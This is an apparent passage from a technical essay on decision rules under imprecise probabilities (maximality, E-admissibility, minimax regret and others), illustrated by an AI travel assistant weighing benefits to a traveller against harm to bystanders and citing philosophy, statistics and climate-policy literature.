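The argument for maximality appeals to unanimity. Bradley says that if every member of the committee a credal set represents ranks one option above another, the choice should respect that ranking. It is hard to see how an assistant could defend booking Fast-with-fee when every member prefers Fast.

Bradley also suggests that maximality may be too permissive. In one of his examples, a coin has a completely unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays slightly more than £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is better only if the coin is almost certain to land heads, but maximality keeps it because such a coin is possible.

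The trip can be just as lopsided. If Fast were worth $1,490 to the traveller, its break-even price with Slow would be $149. Slow would win only in the last dollar of the range, by at most $10, while Fast would win by $990 at the bottom. Maximality keeps both because it depends only on whether the order of two options ever changes, not on how large the differences are or how much of the range favours each option. That is reasonable if nobody can say which end of the range is more plausible, but it leaves the assistant unable to settle choices that most people would find easy. A rule such as minimax regret does use the size of the differences.

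With a range of $100 to $150, Fast and Slow tie at $100, and Slow scores better at every higher price. If maximality rules out an option only when another scores better at every price, it keeps Fast. Walley's definition also rules out any option that another matches or beats in every state and beats in at least one, so it rules out Fast. Bradley agrees that this is enough to reject an option.

### When the range narrows or new options arrive

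Analysts who compare options on several criteria use much the same test without probabilities. *Preference Programming*, by Salo and Hämäläinen, reviews methods that let people give incomplete answers about how much each criterion matters. Someone might say only that one criterion deserves between half and twice the weight of another, and a harm price is a weight of this kind. One option dominates another if it does at least as well at every weighting that fits the answers, and better at some.

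Salo and Hämäläinen point out that further answers cannot overturn such a result. If Fast beats Fast-with-fee at every price from $50 to $150, it also does so on any part of that range. The assistant can therefore remove options early and ask about the price later, if it still needs to. A narrower range may also remove more options. From $90 to $110, Fast and Slow both beat Mixed at every price, which leaves only the choice between Fast and Slow.

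Adding new options can't bring back a removed one either. A better offer might rule out Fast, but it would then rule out Fast-with-fee as well. An assistant that receives offers in batches can therefore filter each batch separately, then filter the combined survivors, and get the same result as if it had compared all the offers at once.

### Computing costs

For n options, interval dominance requires each option's lowest and highest expected score, or 2n calculations. Maximality requires the lowest expected difference for every ordered pair, which Troffaes counts as n² − n. With four options, that is 8 calculations against 12, and with 1,000 options it is 2,000 against 999,000. The difference can matter because, for a general credal set, each calculation is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all linear. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a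 quick first filter and then applying maximality to the remaining options. This is safe because maximality would also remove any option that the filter removes.

Later tests of the filter had mixed results. Nakharutai and colleagues developed a faster method for maximality, which takes one distribution from the credal set and sorts the options by their expected scores under it. The top option can't lose to any other, and each of the rest can lose only to an option above it. This cuts the worst case to n(n − 1)/2 linear programs for n options. On random problems with up to 256 options, the method was faster than the existing ones they tested. Filtering by interval dominance first slowed both this method and the older one it was based on, but helped a third method, which solves one large linear program per option.

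Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, made interval dominance faster to compute, mainly by stopping each calculation as soon as it is clear whether an option can reach the highest of the options' lowest scores. Their method outperformed the standard one unless the number of bounds used to define the credal set was much larger than the numbers of options and outcomes.

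An assistant with a single price range doesn't need linear programs. It can sort the options from best to worst by their scores at $50, then go down the list, tracking the best score so far at $150. Any option that scores below that best at $150 loses to an earlier option at both ends of the range. For the trip, the order at $50 is Fast, Fast-with-fee, Mixed, Slow, and their scores at $150 are −500, −550, −350 and 0. Only Fast-with-fee scores below an earlier option at $150. Even with thousands of options, this takes only one sort and one pass through the list, so there is little reason to use interval dominance instead to save time.

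When several harms each have their own price range, the assistant has to go back to comparing options in pairs. Each comparison is still only a short sum, using the least favourable price for each harm.

Planning several steps ahead is harder because the number of complete plans grows quickly. Twenty choices in a row with two options each make more than a million plans. Backward induction avoids listing them all by starting with the last choice, dropping bad continuations and working back to the first. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* proves that under maximality this gives the same result as comparing all the complete plans. Under interval dominance it may not, because of the problem with common parts. But an assistant can use interval dominance to discard plans as it works backwards, then apply maximality to those that remain, and get the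 same result as applying maximality to every plan.

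## E-admissibility: keeping options that are best at some price

Maximality leaves the traveller with Fast, Mixed and Slow, although Mixed is not the best of the three at any price. E-admissibility is a stricter rule that keeps an option only if it scores best at some price in the range. With a credal set, it keeps option a if the set contains a distribution P for which

E_P[S_a] ≥ E_P[S_b] for every option b,

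where E_P is the expected value under P. A tie for first place is enough.

Troffaes traces the rule to the statistician I. J. Good's 1952 paper "Rational Decisions" and to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi introduced it under its present name in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and developed it in his 1980 book *The Enterprise of Knowledge*. Good and Levi had different reasons for working with sets of probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, interpreters take Good to hold that people can know their own beliefs only imperfectly through introspection, while Levi thought it sometimes rational to make no definite judgement. Good's reason fits a user who has a harm price but can't state it exactly, and Levi's fits a user who has not settled on one.

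Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) also defines a broader rule for people who are undecided about values, such as a harm price, as well as probabilities. An option is V-admissible if it is best under at least one valuation that they have not ruled out. Because B and H are known in the trip example, the two rules keep the same options there.

### Good and bad compromises

| Price | Fast | Mixed | Slow | Best |
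|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 500 | 150 | 0 | Fast |
| $80 | 200 | 0 | 0 | Fast |
| $100 | 0 | −100 | 0 | Fast and Slow |
| $120 | −200 | −200 | 0 | Slow |
| $150 | −500 | −350 | 0 | Slow |

Mixed beats Slow below $80 and beats Fast above $120, so neither rival beats it at every price, and it is maximal. But Mixed is never the best option, because Fast beats it at every price below $120 and Slow beats it at every price above $80. On a graph of score against price, the highest score follows Fast's line down to zero at $100, then follows Slow's flat line. Mixed's line is always below this, and the gap is smallest at $100, where Mixed scores $100 less than the other two.

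Mixed fails because it is a poor compromise. E-admissibility would keep it if it were worth $600 to the traveller instead of $400, because it would then be the best option at harm prices from $80 to $120.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, illustrates this distinction with two leaders who must agree on what to do about a war. George ranks staying first and leaving last, Tony ranks them in reverse, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. Suppose each leader scores his best option 1 and his worst 0. If both score the withdrawal below 0.5, Levi calls it "second worst", and no weighted average of their scores makes it best. If both score it 0.5 or more, he calls it "second best", and an equal weighting puts it at least level with the others. On this scale, Mixed scores 0.3 at both ends of the price range, but would score 0.7 with a benefit of $600.

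A second-best compromise is E-admissible only if views between George's and Tony's also count. If $50 and $150 were the only defensible prices, the $600 version of Mixed would fail, because Fast is best at one and Slow at the other. Levi argues that averages of the two men's views should count, since averaging preserves every comparison on which they agree. A price range, by definition, includes the prices between its endpoints.

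Other sets of prices can have gaps. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) start from a record of options a person definitely rejects and work out which probabilities fit it. Suppose an assistant learns prices this way, and a user definitely rejects the $600 version of Mixed when Fast and Slow are also on offer. The user's price must then be below $80 or above $120, but the assistant can't tell which from the rejection alone. It would have two separate ranges, and it would remove any later option that is best only at prices in the gap between them.

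E-admissibility can keep a hedge, an option that is best in no single state but that a person who doesn't know the true state may sensibly choose. In Troffaes's coin example, the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails always pays less than the right one-sided bet, which pays 4. E-admissibility keeps it because it is best at middling chances of heads. In the trip, any distribution over prices is equivalent to its mean price, so a good hedge would be best at some price within the range. Mixed isn't best at any of those prices, so nobody who maximises the expected score would choose it, however they spread their probability over the prices.

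### How the three rules nest

Every E-admissible option is maximal. If option a is best at some price, no other option scores better at that price, so none can score better at every price. With a credal set, let P be a distribution under which a is best. For any other option b,

min E[S_b − S_a] ≤ E_P[S_b − S_a] ≤ 0.

Maximality removes a only if the minimum on the left is positive for some b, so it keeps a.

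Since maximality removes everything that interval dominance removes, every E-admissible option survives interval dominance too.

For the trip, E-admissibility keeps two options, maximality keeps three, and plain interval dominance keeps all four. For Troffaes's six bets on a coin, the three rules keep three, four and five bets, respectively. The one bet that is maximal but not E-admissible pays 2.35 however the coin lands.

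The first proof requires both rules to treat ties the same way. With a range of $100 to $150, Fast ties with Slow at $100, so it passes E-admissibility as defined above, but Walley's version of maximality removes it. Troffaes's preliminary step avoids the mismatch by removing Fast before either rule applies.

With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always agree. An option is maximal if, for each rival, there is some price at which it does at least as well as that rival. It is E-admissible if there is a single price at which it does at least as well as every rival. These requirements are the same when there is only one rival. Mixed is maximal because it does at least as well as Slow at some prices, such as $50, and at least as well as Fast at others, such as $150. It is not E-admissible because it never does at least as well as both at the same price.

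### The coin flip that beats Mixed

The best-known argument against maximality uses a lottery. Suppose the assistant flips a fair coin and books Fast on heads and Slow on tails. The average benefit is $500 and the average harm 5 units. Mixed does the same 5 units of harm for a benefit of only $400. The coin flip's expected score is

½(1000 − 10λ) + ½(0) = 500 − 5λ,

which is $100 more than Mixed's 400 − 5λ at every price. Once the coin flip is on the list of options, maximality removes Mixed as well.

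The coin doesn't have to be fair, because any lottery that gives Fast a chance between 30% and 70% beats Mixed at every price in the range. Troffaes makes the same argument against the sure thing. A lottery with a 20% chance of the tails bet and an 80% chance of the 3-or-2 bet averages 2.40 on both heads and tails, which is more than the sure thing's 2.35.

The graph shows why such a lottery exists. The lines for Fast and Slow cross at a price of $100, and every lottery between them has a straight line through that point. Changing the odds changes the line's slope, and at even odds the line is parallel to Mixed's, which passes $100 below the crossing.

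Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If the credal set is closed (it includes its own boundary) and an option is not best under any of the distributions in the set, then some lottery over the other options beats it under every one of them. A price range that includes its lowest and highest prices is closed.

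No lottery can beat an E-admissible option at every price in the set. At the price where the option is best, a lottery's expected score is an average of scores no higher than the option's. So if the set is closed and every lottery is available, E-admissibility and maximality keep the same options, a result that goes back to Walley.

### Does the lottery count?

The argument assumes that the assistant could use the coin. Walley thinks it is reasonable to assume that people can choose any lottery over their options. In his 1999 paper, Levi regards such situations as exceptional, and points out that if every lottery were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. An assistant can easily generate a random number, but the user or the operator may forbid it to book trips that way. If so, the lottery is a weak reason to reject Mixed. Levi rejects such options without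 relying on a lottery, because they aren't best under any probability that the person regards as permissible.

Even if the lottery is available, the traveller gets either a trip worth $1,000 or one worth nothing extra, never the average. Someone who would rather have $400 for certain than an even chance of $1,000 will prefer Mixed, which does the same harm on average.

But this objection applies more to the benefit figures than to the rule. If benefits are measured on a scale that reflects this traveller's attitude to risk, Mixed is worth more than half as much as Fast. It does exactly half as much harm as Fast, so it beats both Fast and Slow at the price where those two tie. If that price is in the range, Mixed becomes E-admissible, and the coin flip no longer beats it at every price. An assistant that adds up dollar benefits without asking about risk could therefore remove an option the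 traveller has good reason to want.

A user might also complain that the lottery is unfair, because two travellers with identical requests could get different trips. The travellers have the same chances beforehand, which may satisfy people who agreed to the coin flip but probably not those who learn of it later. The lottery is only an argument against Mixed, and the assistant doesn't have to run it. Fast and Slow are both E-admissible, so the assistant can avoid the problem by booking either one outright.

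An assistant with many users can get the same averages without randomness. Suppose 1,000 travellers face the same four options. Booking Mixed for all of them gives a total benefit of $400,000 and 5,000 units of harm. Booking Fast for half and Slow for half gives $500,000 and the same harm. This assumes that the harm of each Fast trip does not depend on how many others take it, which would be false on a road that slows down as it fills.

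The extra $100,000 is spread unevenly. Compared with Mixed, each Fast traveller gains $600 and each Slow traveller loses $400. If every Fast traveller paid a Slow traveller $500, everyone would end up with $500, $100 more than under Mixed. Without such payments, Slow travellers can fairly object that an assistant meant to serve them gave up their $400 to benefit strangers. The split is easier to defend when one traveller makes the same trip many times, because the gains and losses fall on the same person.

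### Comparing in pairs

Maximality has the advantage that the assistant can always explain a rejection by naming one better option. For example, it can explain removing Fast-with-fee by pointing to Fast. E-admissibility also removes Mixed, although Fast does worse than Mixed at $150 and Slow does worse at $50. If the traveller asks what would have been better than Mixed, the assistant can only reply that either Fast or Slow would have been, depending on the price.

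Under a related consistency principle, if Mixed is acceptable in a choice against Fast and in a choice against Slow, it should be acceptable when all three are on offer. Maximality always satisfies this principle, but E-admissibility can violate it. Levi, who names the economist Amartya Sen among the defenders of maximality, accepts the violation. He argues that choosing an E-admissible option does not commit a person to the probability that makes it best, so their choices in different situations need not fit a single ranking.

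Because of this violation, the assistant should keep the options it has removed on file until the booking is complete. If both versions of Fast sell out, Mixed competes only with Slow, is best at harm prices below $80, and passes again.

Levi mainly objects that pairwise comparison doesn't account for how good a compromise is. He describes two gambles on an event whose probability is completely unknown. One wins $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. The third option is to decline both. At any probability, at least one gamble has an expected gain of $5 or more, so declining is never best. If every payoff from the gambles is reduced by $10, declining is best when the probability is between 45% and 55%. Maximality keeps all three options in both versions because no option beats another at every probability.

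In the trip example, maximality would keep Mixed even if its benefit were only $260. Mixed would then never beat Slow or Fast by more than $10, and at every price the best option would beat Mixed by at least $240. Maximality keeps Mixed and E-admissibility rejects it whenever its benefit is between $250 and $500.

Making every lottery available does not completely remove the disagreement between E-admissibility and maximality. Schervish and colleagues construct two credal sets that differ by a single distribution on the boundary, and an option that ties for best under that distribution but is not best under any other distribution in either set. E-admissibility keeps the option with the set that contains the distribution and removes it with the other. Maximality gives the same answer for both sets, even after all the lotteries are added, so comparing options in pairs cannot always reproduce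 E-admissibility. The example needs at least one set with part of its boundary missing, so it doesn't affect a price range that includes both ends.

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, derives both rules from conditions on choices, without assuming a credal set at the start. The two rules share a group of conditions, which he calls Archimedean. To reject an option is to be convinced that some other available option is better, by enough that one would pay a small amount to swap, even if one can't say which option it is or how much one would pay. Adding the same gamble to every option must also leave the choice unchanged, a condition that plain interval dominance fails because its verdict depends on where the harm scale has its zero. One further condition then gives each rule:

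- Binarity. A person keeps an option in a larger set exactly when they would keep it against each of the others in a pair. Together with the shared conditions, this gives maximality.
- Mixing. If a person would reject an option once mixtures of its rivals joined the list, they must also reject it without those mixtures. Together with the shared conditions, this gives E-admissibility.

Mixing applies the coin-flip argument even when no lottery is available. It requires the assistant to remove Mixed because a blend of Fast and Slow would beat it.

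De Bock also proves that anyone who accepts both conditions must maximise expected value under a single probability distribution, which in the trip example means using a single price. An assistant that acts on a range therefore has to give up one of the conditions. The case for keeping mixing is strong when the assistant handles many similar trips, or when the benefit figures already reflect how users feel about risk. Binarity is more attractive when the assistant must justify each rejection to a user, or when its benefit figures are rough. Some users may also want Mixed because minimax regret picks it, which is a reason neither condition captures.

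### How much of the range supports an option

In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) measure how close a maximal option that is not E-admissible comes to being E-admissible. They allow a different distribution for each comparison with a rival, as maximality does, but require the distributions to lie within a chosen distance of one another. The criterion is equivalent to E-admissibility when that distance is zero and to maximality when it is large enough.

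Mixed is at least as good as Slow only at a price of $80 or less, and at least as good as Fast only at $120 or more. No price meets both conditions, and the gap between them is $40. Raising Mixed's benefit to $450 would narrow the gap to $20, and raising it to $500 would close it. The assistant could keep options that narrowly fail by allowing a small gap, though someone would have to decide how small.

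For options that pass, Jansen and colleagues measure the extent of E-admissibility, the size of the set of distributions under which the option is best. In their example, the chance of a certain state is between 30% and 80%. One option is best from 50% up and another from 50% down, so their extents are 0.3 and 0.2. They say only that it "could be argued" that the option with the larger extent is preferable. With more than two states, a set of distributions can be long but very thin, so they add a second measure based on the largest cube-like region that fits inside the set.

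For a price range, an option's extent is the length of the interval on which it is best. To find these intervals, the assistant can start with the best option at the lowest price, move up to the first break-even price where another option overtakes it, and repeat from that option. In the trip, Fast is best from $50 to $100 and Slow is best from $100 to $150, so each has an extent of $50.

A longer interval does not imply a higher chance of being right, because a price range doesn't specify which of its prices are likelier. The intervals' relative lengths also depend on the scale used to describe the same prices. Fast is best on half the range when the price is in dollars per unit of harm. On a logarithmic scale its share is 63%, because going from $50 to $100 doubles the price, while going from $100 to $150 raises it by only half. If the assistant measured units of harm per dollar instead,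 Fast's share would be 75%.

The length of the price interval over which an option is best also depends on which other options are available. The version of Mixed worth $600 is best from $80 to $120, a longer interval than Fast or Slow has. Suppose we add an option worth $700 that does 6 units of harm. The new option is best from $75 to $100, which leaves Mixed only $100 to $120, the shortest interval of the four. Yet Mixed still beats Fast and Slow at the same prices as before.

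If the range comes from a panel of people, counting the members who favour each option is more informative than measuring the interval. Suppose one member sets the price at $50 and nine choose prices from $110 to $150. Fast and Slow are still best over equal lengths of the interval, but nine of the ten members favour Slow. But this count is evidence about the right price only if the members know something about it and did not simply copy one another.

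An option's interval does show how far off the assistant's price guess can be before another option becomes better. If the guess is $75, the true price could be up to $25 higher or lower and Fast would still be best. If the guess is $98, an error of $3 could make Slow better, although Fast's interval is just as long.

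## Rules that always name one option: worst case, best case, midpoint and regret

E-admissibility leaves the traveller with Fast and Slow, but the assistant can book only one. Some rules avoid this by always leaving a single option, apart from ties. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, call these rules "indecision-resistant". In the trip example, three of the best known each amount to using a single harm price, although their definitions don't include one.

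### Three rules that amount to a price

The worst-case rule, or Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected score over the credal set is highest. The best-case rule, or Γ-maximax, picks the option whose highest expected score is highest. A third rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks options by a weighted mixture:

η × (lowest score) + (1 − η) × (highest score).

The weight η (eta) ranges from 0 (the best-case rule) to 1 (the worst-case rule). Kikuti and colleagues interpret it as a degree of aversion to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities.

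Suppose no option has negative harm. Each option's score is then lowest at $150 and highest at $50, so the mixture is

η(B − 150H) + (1 − η)(B − 50H) = B − (50 + 100η)H.

This is the ordinary score at a price of 50 + 100η dollars. The worst-case rule is the same as using $150, the best-case rule $50, and every other mixture a price in between.

| Rule | Price | Fast | Mixed | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
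| Best case | $50 | 500 | 150 | 0 | Fast |
| Hurwicz, η = 0.3 | $80 | 200 | 0 | 0 | Fast |
| Hurwicz, η = 0.5 | $100 | 0 | −100 | 0 | Fast and Slow tie |
| Worst case | $150 | −500 | −350 | 0 | Slow |

The worst-case rule makes sense for someone who mainly wants to protect bystanders, who have no say in the booking. If the assistant prices harm at $150, nobody who accepts the range can complain that the price is too low. The disadvantage falls on the traveller, who gives up a trip that would have scored $500 higher if the right price was $50.

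The best-case rule gives the user the benefit of the doubt. It may appeal to people who think anyone who wants to restrict a choice should first show that the harm is large, but it resolves every doubt against the people who were not consulted.

A Hurwicz mixture allows a compromise between the worst and best cases, but someone still has to choose the weight η. Choosing η = 0.3 is the same as choosing a price of $80, and a person who cannot defend $80 will usually find 0.3 no easier to defend. They might base η on the user's attitude to ambiguity in other decisions, but it isn't obvious why that attitude should determine how heavily to weigh harm to other people.

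Troffaes observes that the worst-case and best-case rules usually select one option even under complete ignorance. With a price range of $0 to $1 million, the worst-case rule would still pick Slow and the best-case rule would still pick Fast. A definite answer from either rule therefore doesn't show that the evidence is good. Better evidence can also reverse the answer. If it lowered the top of the range from $150 to $90, the worst-case rule would switch from Slow to Fast. Under maximality and E-admissibility, by contrast, a rejected option stays rejected when the range narrows.

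### Options that help other people

The reduction to one price fails when some options benefit third parties and others don't. Suppose a new option, P, gives the user nothing but spares other people one unit of harm (B = 0, H = −1), while another, Q, gives the user $80 and doesn't affect anyone else (B = 80, H = 0). The assistant could also measure harm relative to P, which makes P's harm zero and Q's harm one unit.

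| Option | H | Score at λ = 50 | Score at λ = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 50 | 150 |
| Q | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| P, counting from P's level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, counting from P's level | 1 | 30 | −70 |

The worst-case rule first picks Q, because its lowest score is 80 and P's is 50. If we count harm from P's level instead, the rule picks P, because P's lowest score is 0 and Q's is −70. Either way, Q gives the user $80 more than P and leaves other people one unit worse off, so the break-even price is still $80. Counting from P's level also makes the best-case rule switch from P to Q.

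The reversal happens because a benefit to others is worth least at the bottom of the price range. The worst-case rule therefore values a unit of harm caused at $150 but a unit prevented at only $50. A Hurwicz mixture with weight η on the worst case values them at 50 + 100η and 150 − 100η. These are equal only at η = 0.5, where both are $100, so the midpoint is the only mixture whose answer doesn't depend on where the harm scale's zero is set.

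The trip shows how much the zero can matter. These are the lowest scores of the three main options when harm is measured from each in turn:

| Harm measured from | Fast | Mixed | Slow | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −500 | −350 | 0 | Slow |
| Mixed | 250 | 400 | 250 | Mixed |
| Fast | 1,000 | 650 | 500 | Fast |

Each time, the rule picks the option used as the zero point, because that option's score doesn't vary with the price. So anyone who wants to sell Fast tickets would want the assistant to use Fast as the zero point. In the middle row, the rule picks Mixed, which is not the best option at any price. Troffaes proves that a best-case choice is always E-admissible, but a worst-case choice is only guaranteed to be maximal.

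An operator can prevent this by setting the zero at or below the harm of the least harmful option. No harm is then negative, so the worst-case rule always uses $150. But it would be simpler to write "use $150" into the assistant's instructions.

If doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, it could be reasonable to charge $150 per unit of harm done and credit $50 per unit prevented, measured against what would happen if the assistant did nothing. But this policy can waste money. Suppose the assistant chooses between P and Q, then decides separately whether to accept R, which gives the user $120 and does one unit of harm. The worst-case rule picks Q and rejects R, because 120 − 150 is negative. The user ends up with $80 and no net harm is done, but P and R together would have given the user $120, also with no net harm. Kikuti and colleagues give a related example in which applying the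 worst-case rule at each later step discards the choices needed for the best plan overall.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret at a given price is how far its score falls below the best available score at that price. Minimax regret, which planners also call "least worst regret", picks the option whose largest regret over the range is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) reports that Britain's National Grid uses this rule each year to decide which network upgrades to start.

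As with maximality, the assistant only has to check the two ends of the range. With two options, minimax regret gives the same choice as the midpoint price. Suppose one option does h more units of harm than the other, and their break-even price λ* is inside the range. The more harmful option's maximum regret is h(150 − λ*), at the top of the range, and the other's is h(λ* − 50), at the bottom. The more harmful option has the smaller maximum regret if λ* is above $100, which is also when it scores higher at the $100 midpoint. For P and Q, λ* is $80. P could fall short by up to $30 and Q by up to $70, so the rule picks P.

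The regret rule's answer does not depend on the zero point, because anything that adds the same amount to every option's score at a given price cancels out of the regrets. Anderson and Zachary consider this a major advantage in planning. For example, British homes might switch to hydrogen heating, which would require expensive new infrastructure whatever power stations the country builds. A worst-case rule based on total costs would let that expense influence the choice of power stations, but the regret rule would not.

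They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn from 0 to 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised the average cost would get 0.325, only slightly lower than minimax regret. Minimax regret might do worse if one scenario were much more likely than the other.

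With all four trips available, minimax regret no longer matches the midpoint price:

| Option | Regret at λ = 50 | Regret at λ = 150 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Mixed | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Slow | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Fast-with-fee | 50 | 550 | 550 |

The rule picks Mixed, although Mixed isn't the best option at any price and scores lowest of the four at $100. The argument for Mixed is that it can't fall short of the best option by more than $350, while Fast and Slow can each fall short by $500. An operator who has to answer to people who favor prices at opposite ends of the range may value that limit.

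Flipping a coin between Fast and Slow lowers the largest regret to $250, because the expected score is $250 below the best option's at either end of the range. After the flip, though, the shortfall could still be $500, so someone who wants to limit it on this particular trip has a reason to prefer Mixed.

When lotteries are available, minimax regret can also lead back to a single price. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) explains that a minimax choice is typically also the best choice under one particular probability distribution, the "least favorable prior", which depends on the available options. For the coin flip, this prior is an even chance of $50 or $150, with a mean of $100. If Fast were worth $1,200 instead of $1,000, the mean would move to $120, the new price at which Fast and Slow break even. It is hard to see why the price of harm to bystanders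 should rise because the traveller values the journey more.

### The effect of options nobody chooses

If only Fast and Mixed are available, minimax regret picks Fast, because their break-even price of $120 is above the midpoint. If only Mixed and Slow are available, it picks Slow. With all three available, it picks Mixed, even though Mixed loses to each of the others in a pair. If Slow sold out while the traveller was deciding, the assistant would have to switch its recommendation from Mixed to Fast.

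*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example and notes that this never happens under the worst-case rule, because adding or removing options does not change the order of the others. Minimax regret in effect applies the worst-case rule after subtracting the best available score at each price from every option's score. This makes the original zero point irrelevant, but it also makes the result depend on which options are listed.

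A seller could exploit this. Suppose an airline wants to sell a Fast ticket, so it lists a private charter that it doesn't expect anyone to buy. The charter is worth $2,000 to the traveller and does 25 units of harm, so it scores 750 at a harm price of $50 and −1,750 at $150. The largest regrets are now 500 for Fast, 600 for Mixed, 750 for Slow and 1,750 for the charter, so the rule picks Fast. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative.

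Adding or removing Fast-with-fee doesn't have this effect, because it is never the best option and so doesn't change the regret of any other option. With a price range, a new option can change the choice among the existing ones only if it beats all of them at $50 or at $150. An assistant could therefore check that any offer that comes out best at either price is real. Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring regret from the median option in each scenario instead of the best one. This is harder to manipulate because one extreme option has little effect on the median.

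The problem can arise without any manipulation. In one of their examples, a planner can carry out any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs add up. Minimax regret selects only Y when all three are available, but it selects both X and Y when Z is unavailable, even though it did not select Z before.

They also show that the problem is hard to avoid when there are at least three options and the rule minimises a continuous function of the regrets, with higher regrets never improving an option's standing. If changing one option never affects how such a rule orders two others, the rule must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. For a price range, that means using a single price.

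### Climate policy with a range of discount rates

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies minimax regret to a dispute much like the one over harm prices. Economists disagree about the discount rate for climate damage, partly because future growth is uncertain and partly because they disagree about how much future people's welfare should count. The paper argues against settling on a single rate and uses a range of 1% to 7%. It builds on *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021), which used the same rule for uncertainty about climate models alone.

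In their 2022 study, DeCanio and colleagues combined seven discount rates with six climate models. The most sensitive model projects 55% more warming per tonne of carbon than the least sensitive. For each of the 42 combinations, they calculated the path of emission cuts that minimises the discounted total of abatement costs and climate damage. They added a policy of no cuts, making 43 policies in all, and worked out how much worse each policy would be under each combination than the best policy for that combination.

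They did this for nine settings of the cost of cutting emissions and the severity of damage. Each time, minimax regret picked a policy designed for a discount rate of 2%. In seven of the nine settings, that policy kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model was right. In the middle setting, the largest regret from a policy designed for a 7% rate and the same climate model was about 19 times the chosen policy's, and the largest regret from doing nothing was about 160 times the chosen policy's.

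A compromise between weights on future harm can be close to the low end of the range of discount rates, even though the middle of that range is 4%, because the weight falls fastest when rates are low. With continuous discounting, which the study uses, $1 of damage in 100 years counts for 37 cents today at a rate of 1%, less than 2 cents at 4%, and less than a tenth of a cent at 7%. Halfway between the highest and lowest of these weights is about 18 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. This is only a rough guide, because real damage is spread over many dates.

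In the middle setting, policies designed for 3% or more had their largest regrets when the true rate was 1%, so the bottom of the range matters a great deal. Some economists defend a rate of zero, but the study's model has no solution there, so 1% stands in for the lowest rates. Extending the range below 1% would probably have favoured an even lower rate.

The menu problem is less serious here than in the trip example. The list already contains the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, so adding another policy couldn't change the regrets of the existing ones. A new policy could still beat the chosen one if its largest regret were smaller, and adding discount rates or climate models could change the regrets.

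The study also assumes that emissions without any policy rise through this century, level off until about 2150 and then fall. The planner commits to one path at the start and never revises it. The paths can include removing more carbon from the air than the world emits, which the study calls highly speculative at the scale needed. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes the model as relatively simple and notes that the shapes of the cost and damage functions are uncertain too. The nine settings cover some of that uncertainty, but the regret calculation doesn't include it.

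DeCanio and colleagues suggest that minimax regret could help people with incompatible values agree, because it limits how far the policy falls short by anyone's standards. But comparing one person's shortfall with another's requires a common scale, which in the trip example is dollars. If the assistant divides every score by the harm price, the scores are in units of harm and the ranking at each price stays the same. However, minimax regret now picks Fast instead of Mixed, because Fast falls short by only 3.3 units at $150, while at $50 Mixed falls short by 7 and Slow by 10.

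The climate study measures each regret as a present value at the discount rate being considered. Low rates make the present value of distant costs and damage larger, so the people who favour 1% strongly influence the result. Someone who favours 5% could agree that the policy should minimise the largest regret but object to measuring regret this way.

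## Whether an unsettled choice is a tie

At a harm price of exactly $100, Fast and Slow both score zero, and the assistant loses nothing by booking either. Over the whole range from $50 to $150, there is also no winner. But a small change to one of the options shows that the two situations are different, so the assistant should not treat them alike by flipping a coin in both.

### The small-improvement test

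Suppose the seller adds a free lunch worth $10 to Fast. At a price of $100, Fast now scores 10 and Slow still scores 0, so the lunch breaks the tie. Over the whole range, however, the lunch only moves the break-even price from $100 to $101, so the choice stays unsettled. The extra would have to be worth more than $500 for Fast to score higher at every price.

Philosophers use the same test on hard choices of other kinds, such as a choice between two very different careers. The philosopher Ruth Chang credits it to Ronald de Sousa and sets out its steps in *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002). For the trip, with "better" meaning better at every price in the range, they are:

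1. Fast is not better than Slow, and Slow is not better than Fast.
2. Fast with lunch is better than Fast.
3. Fast with lunch is not better than Slow.
4. So Fast and Slow are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other.

Fast-with-fee also shows that an unsettled choice is not a tie. Its break-even price with Slow is $95, so the choice between them is unsettled too. If "unsettled" meant "equal", Slow would be equal to both Fast and Fast-with-fee, and those two would be equal to each other, but Fast is $50 better than Fast-with-fee at every price.

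The improvement has to be small compared with the span of values for which the choice is unsettled. If prices ran from $99.50 to $100.50, the choice would be unsettled only when Fast was worth between $995 and $1,005, and the lunch would settle it. If the range shrank to a single price, only a tie would leave the choice unsettled.

### What a coin flip can settle

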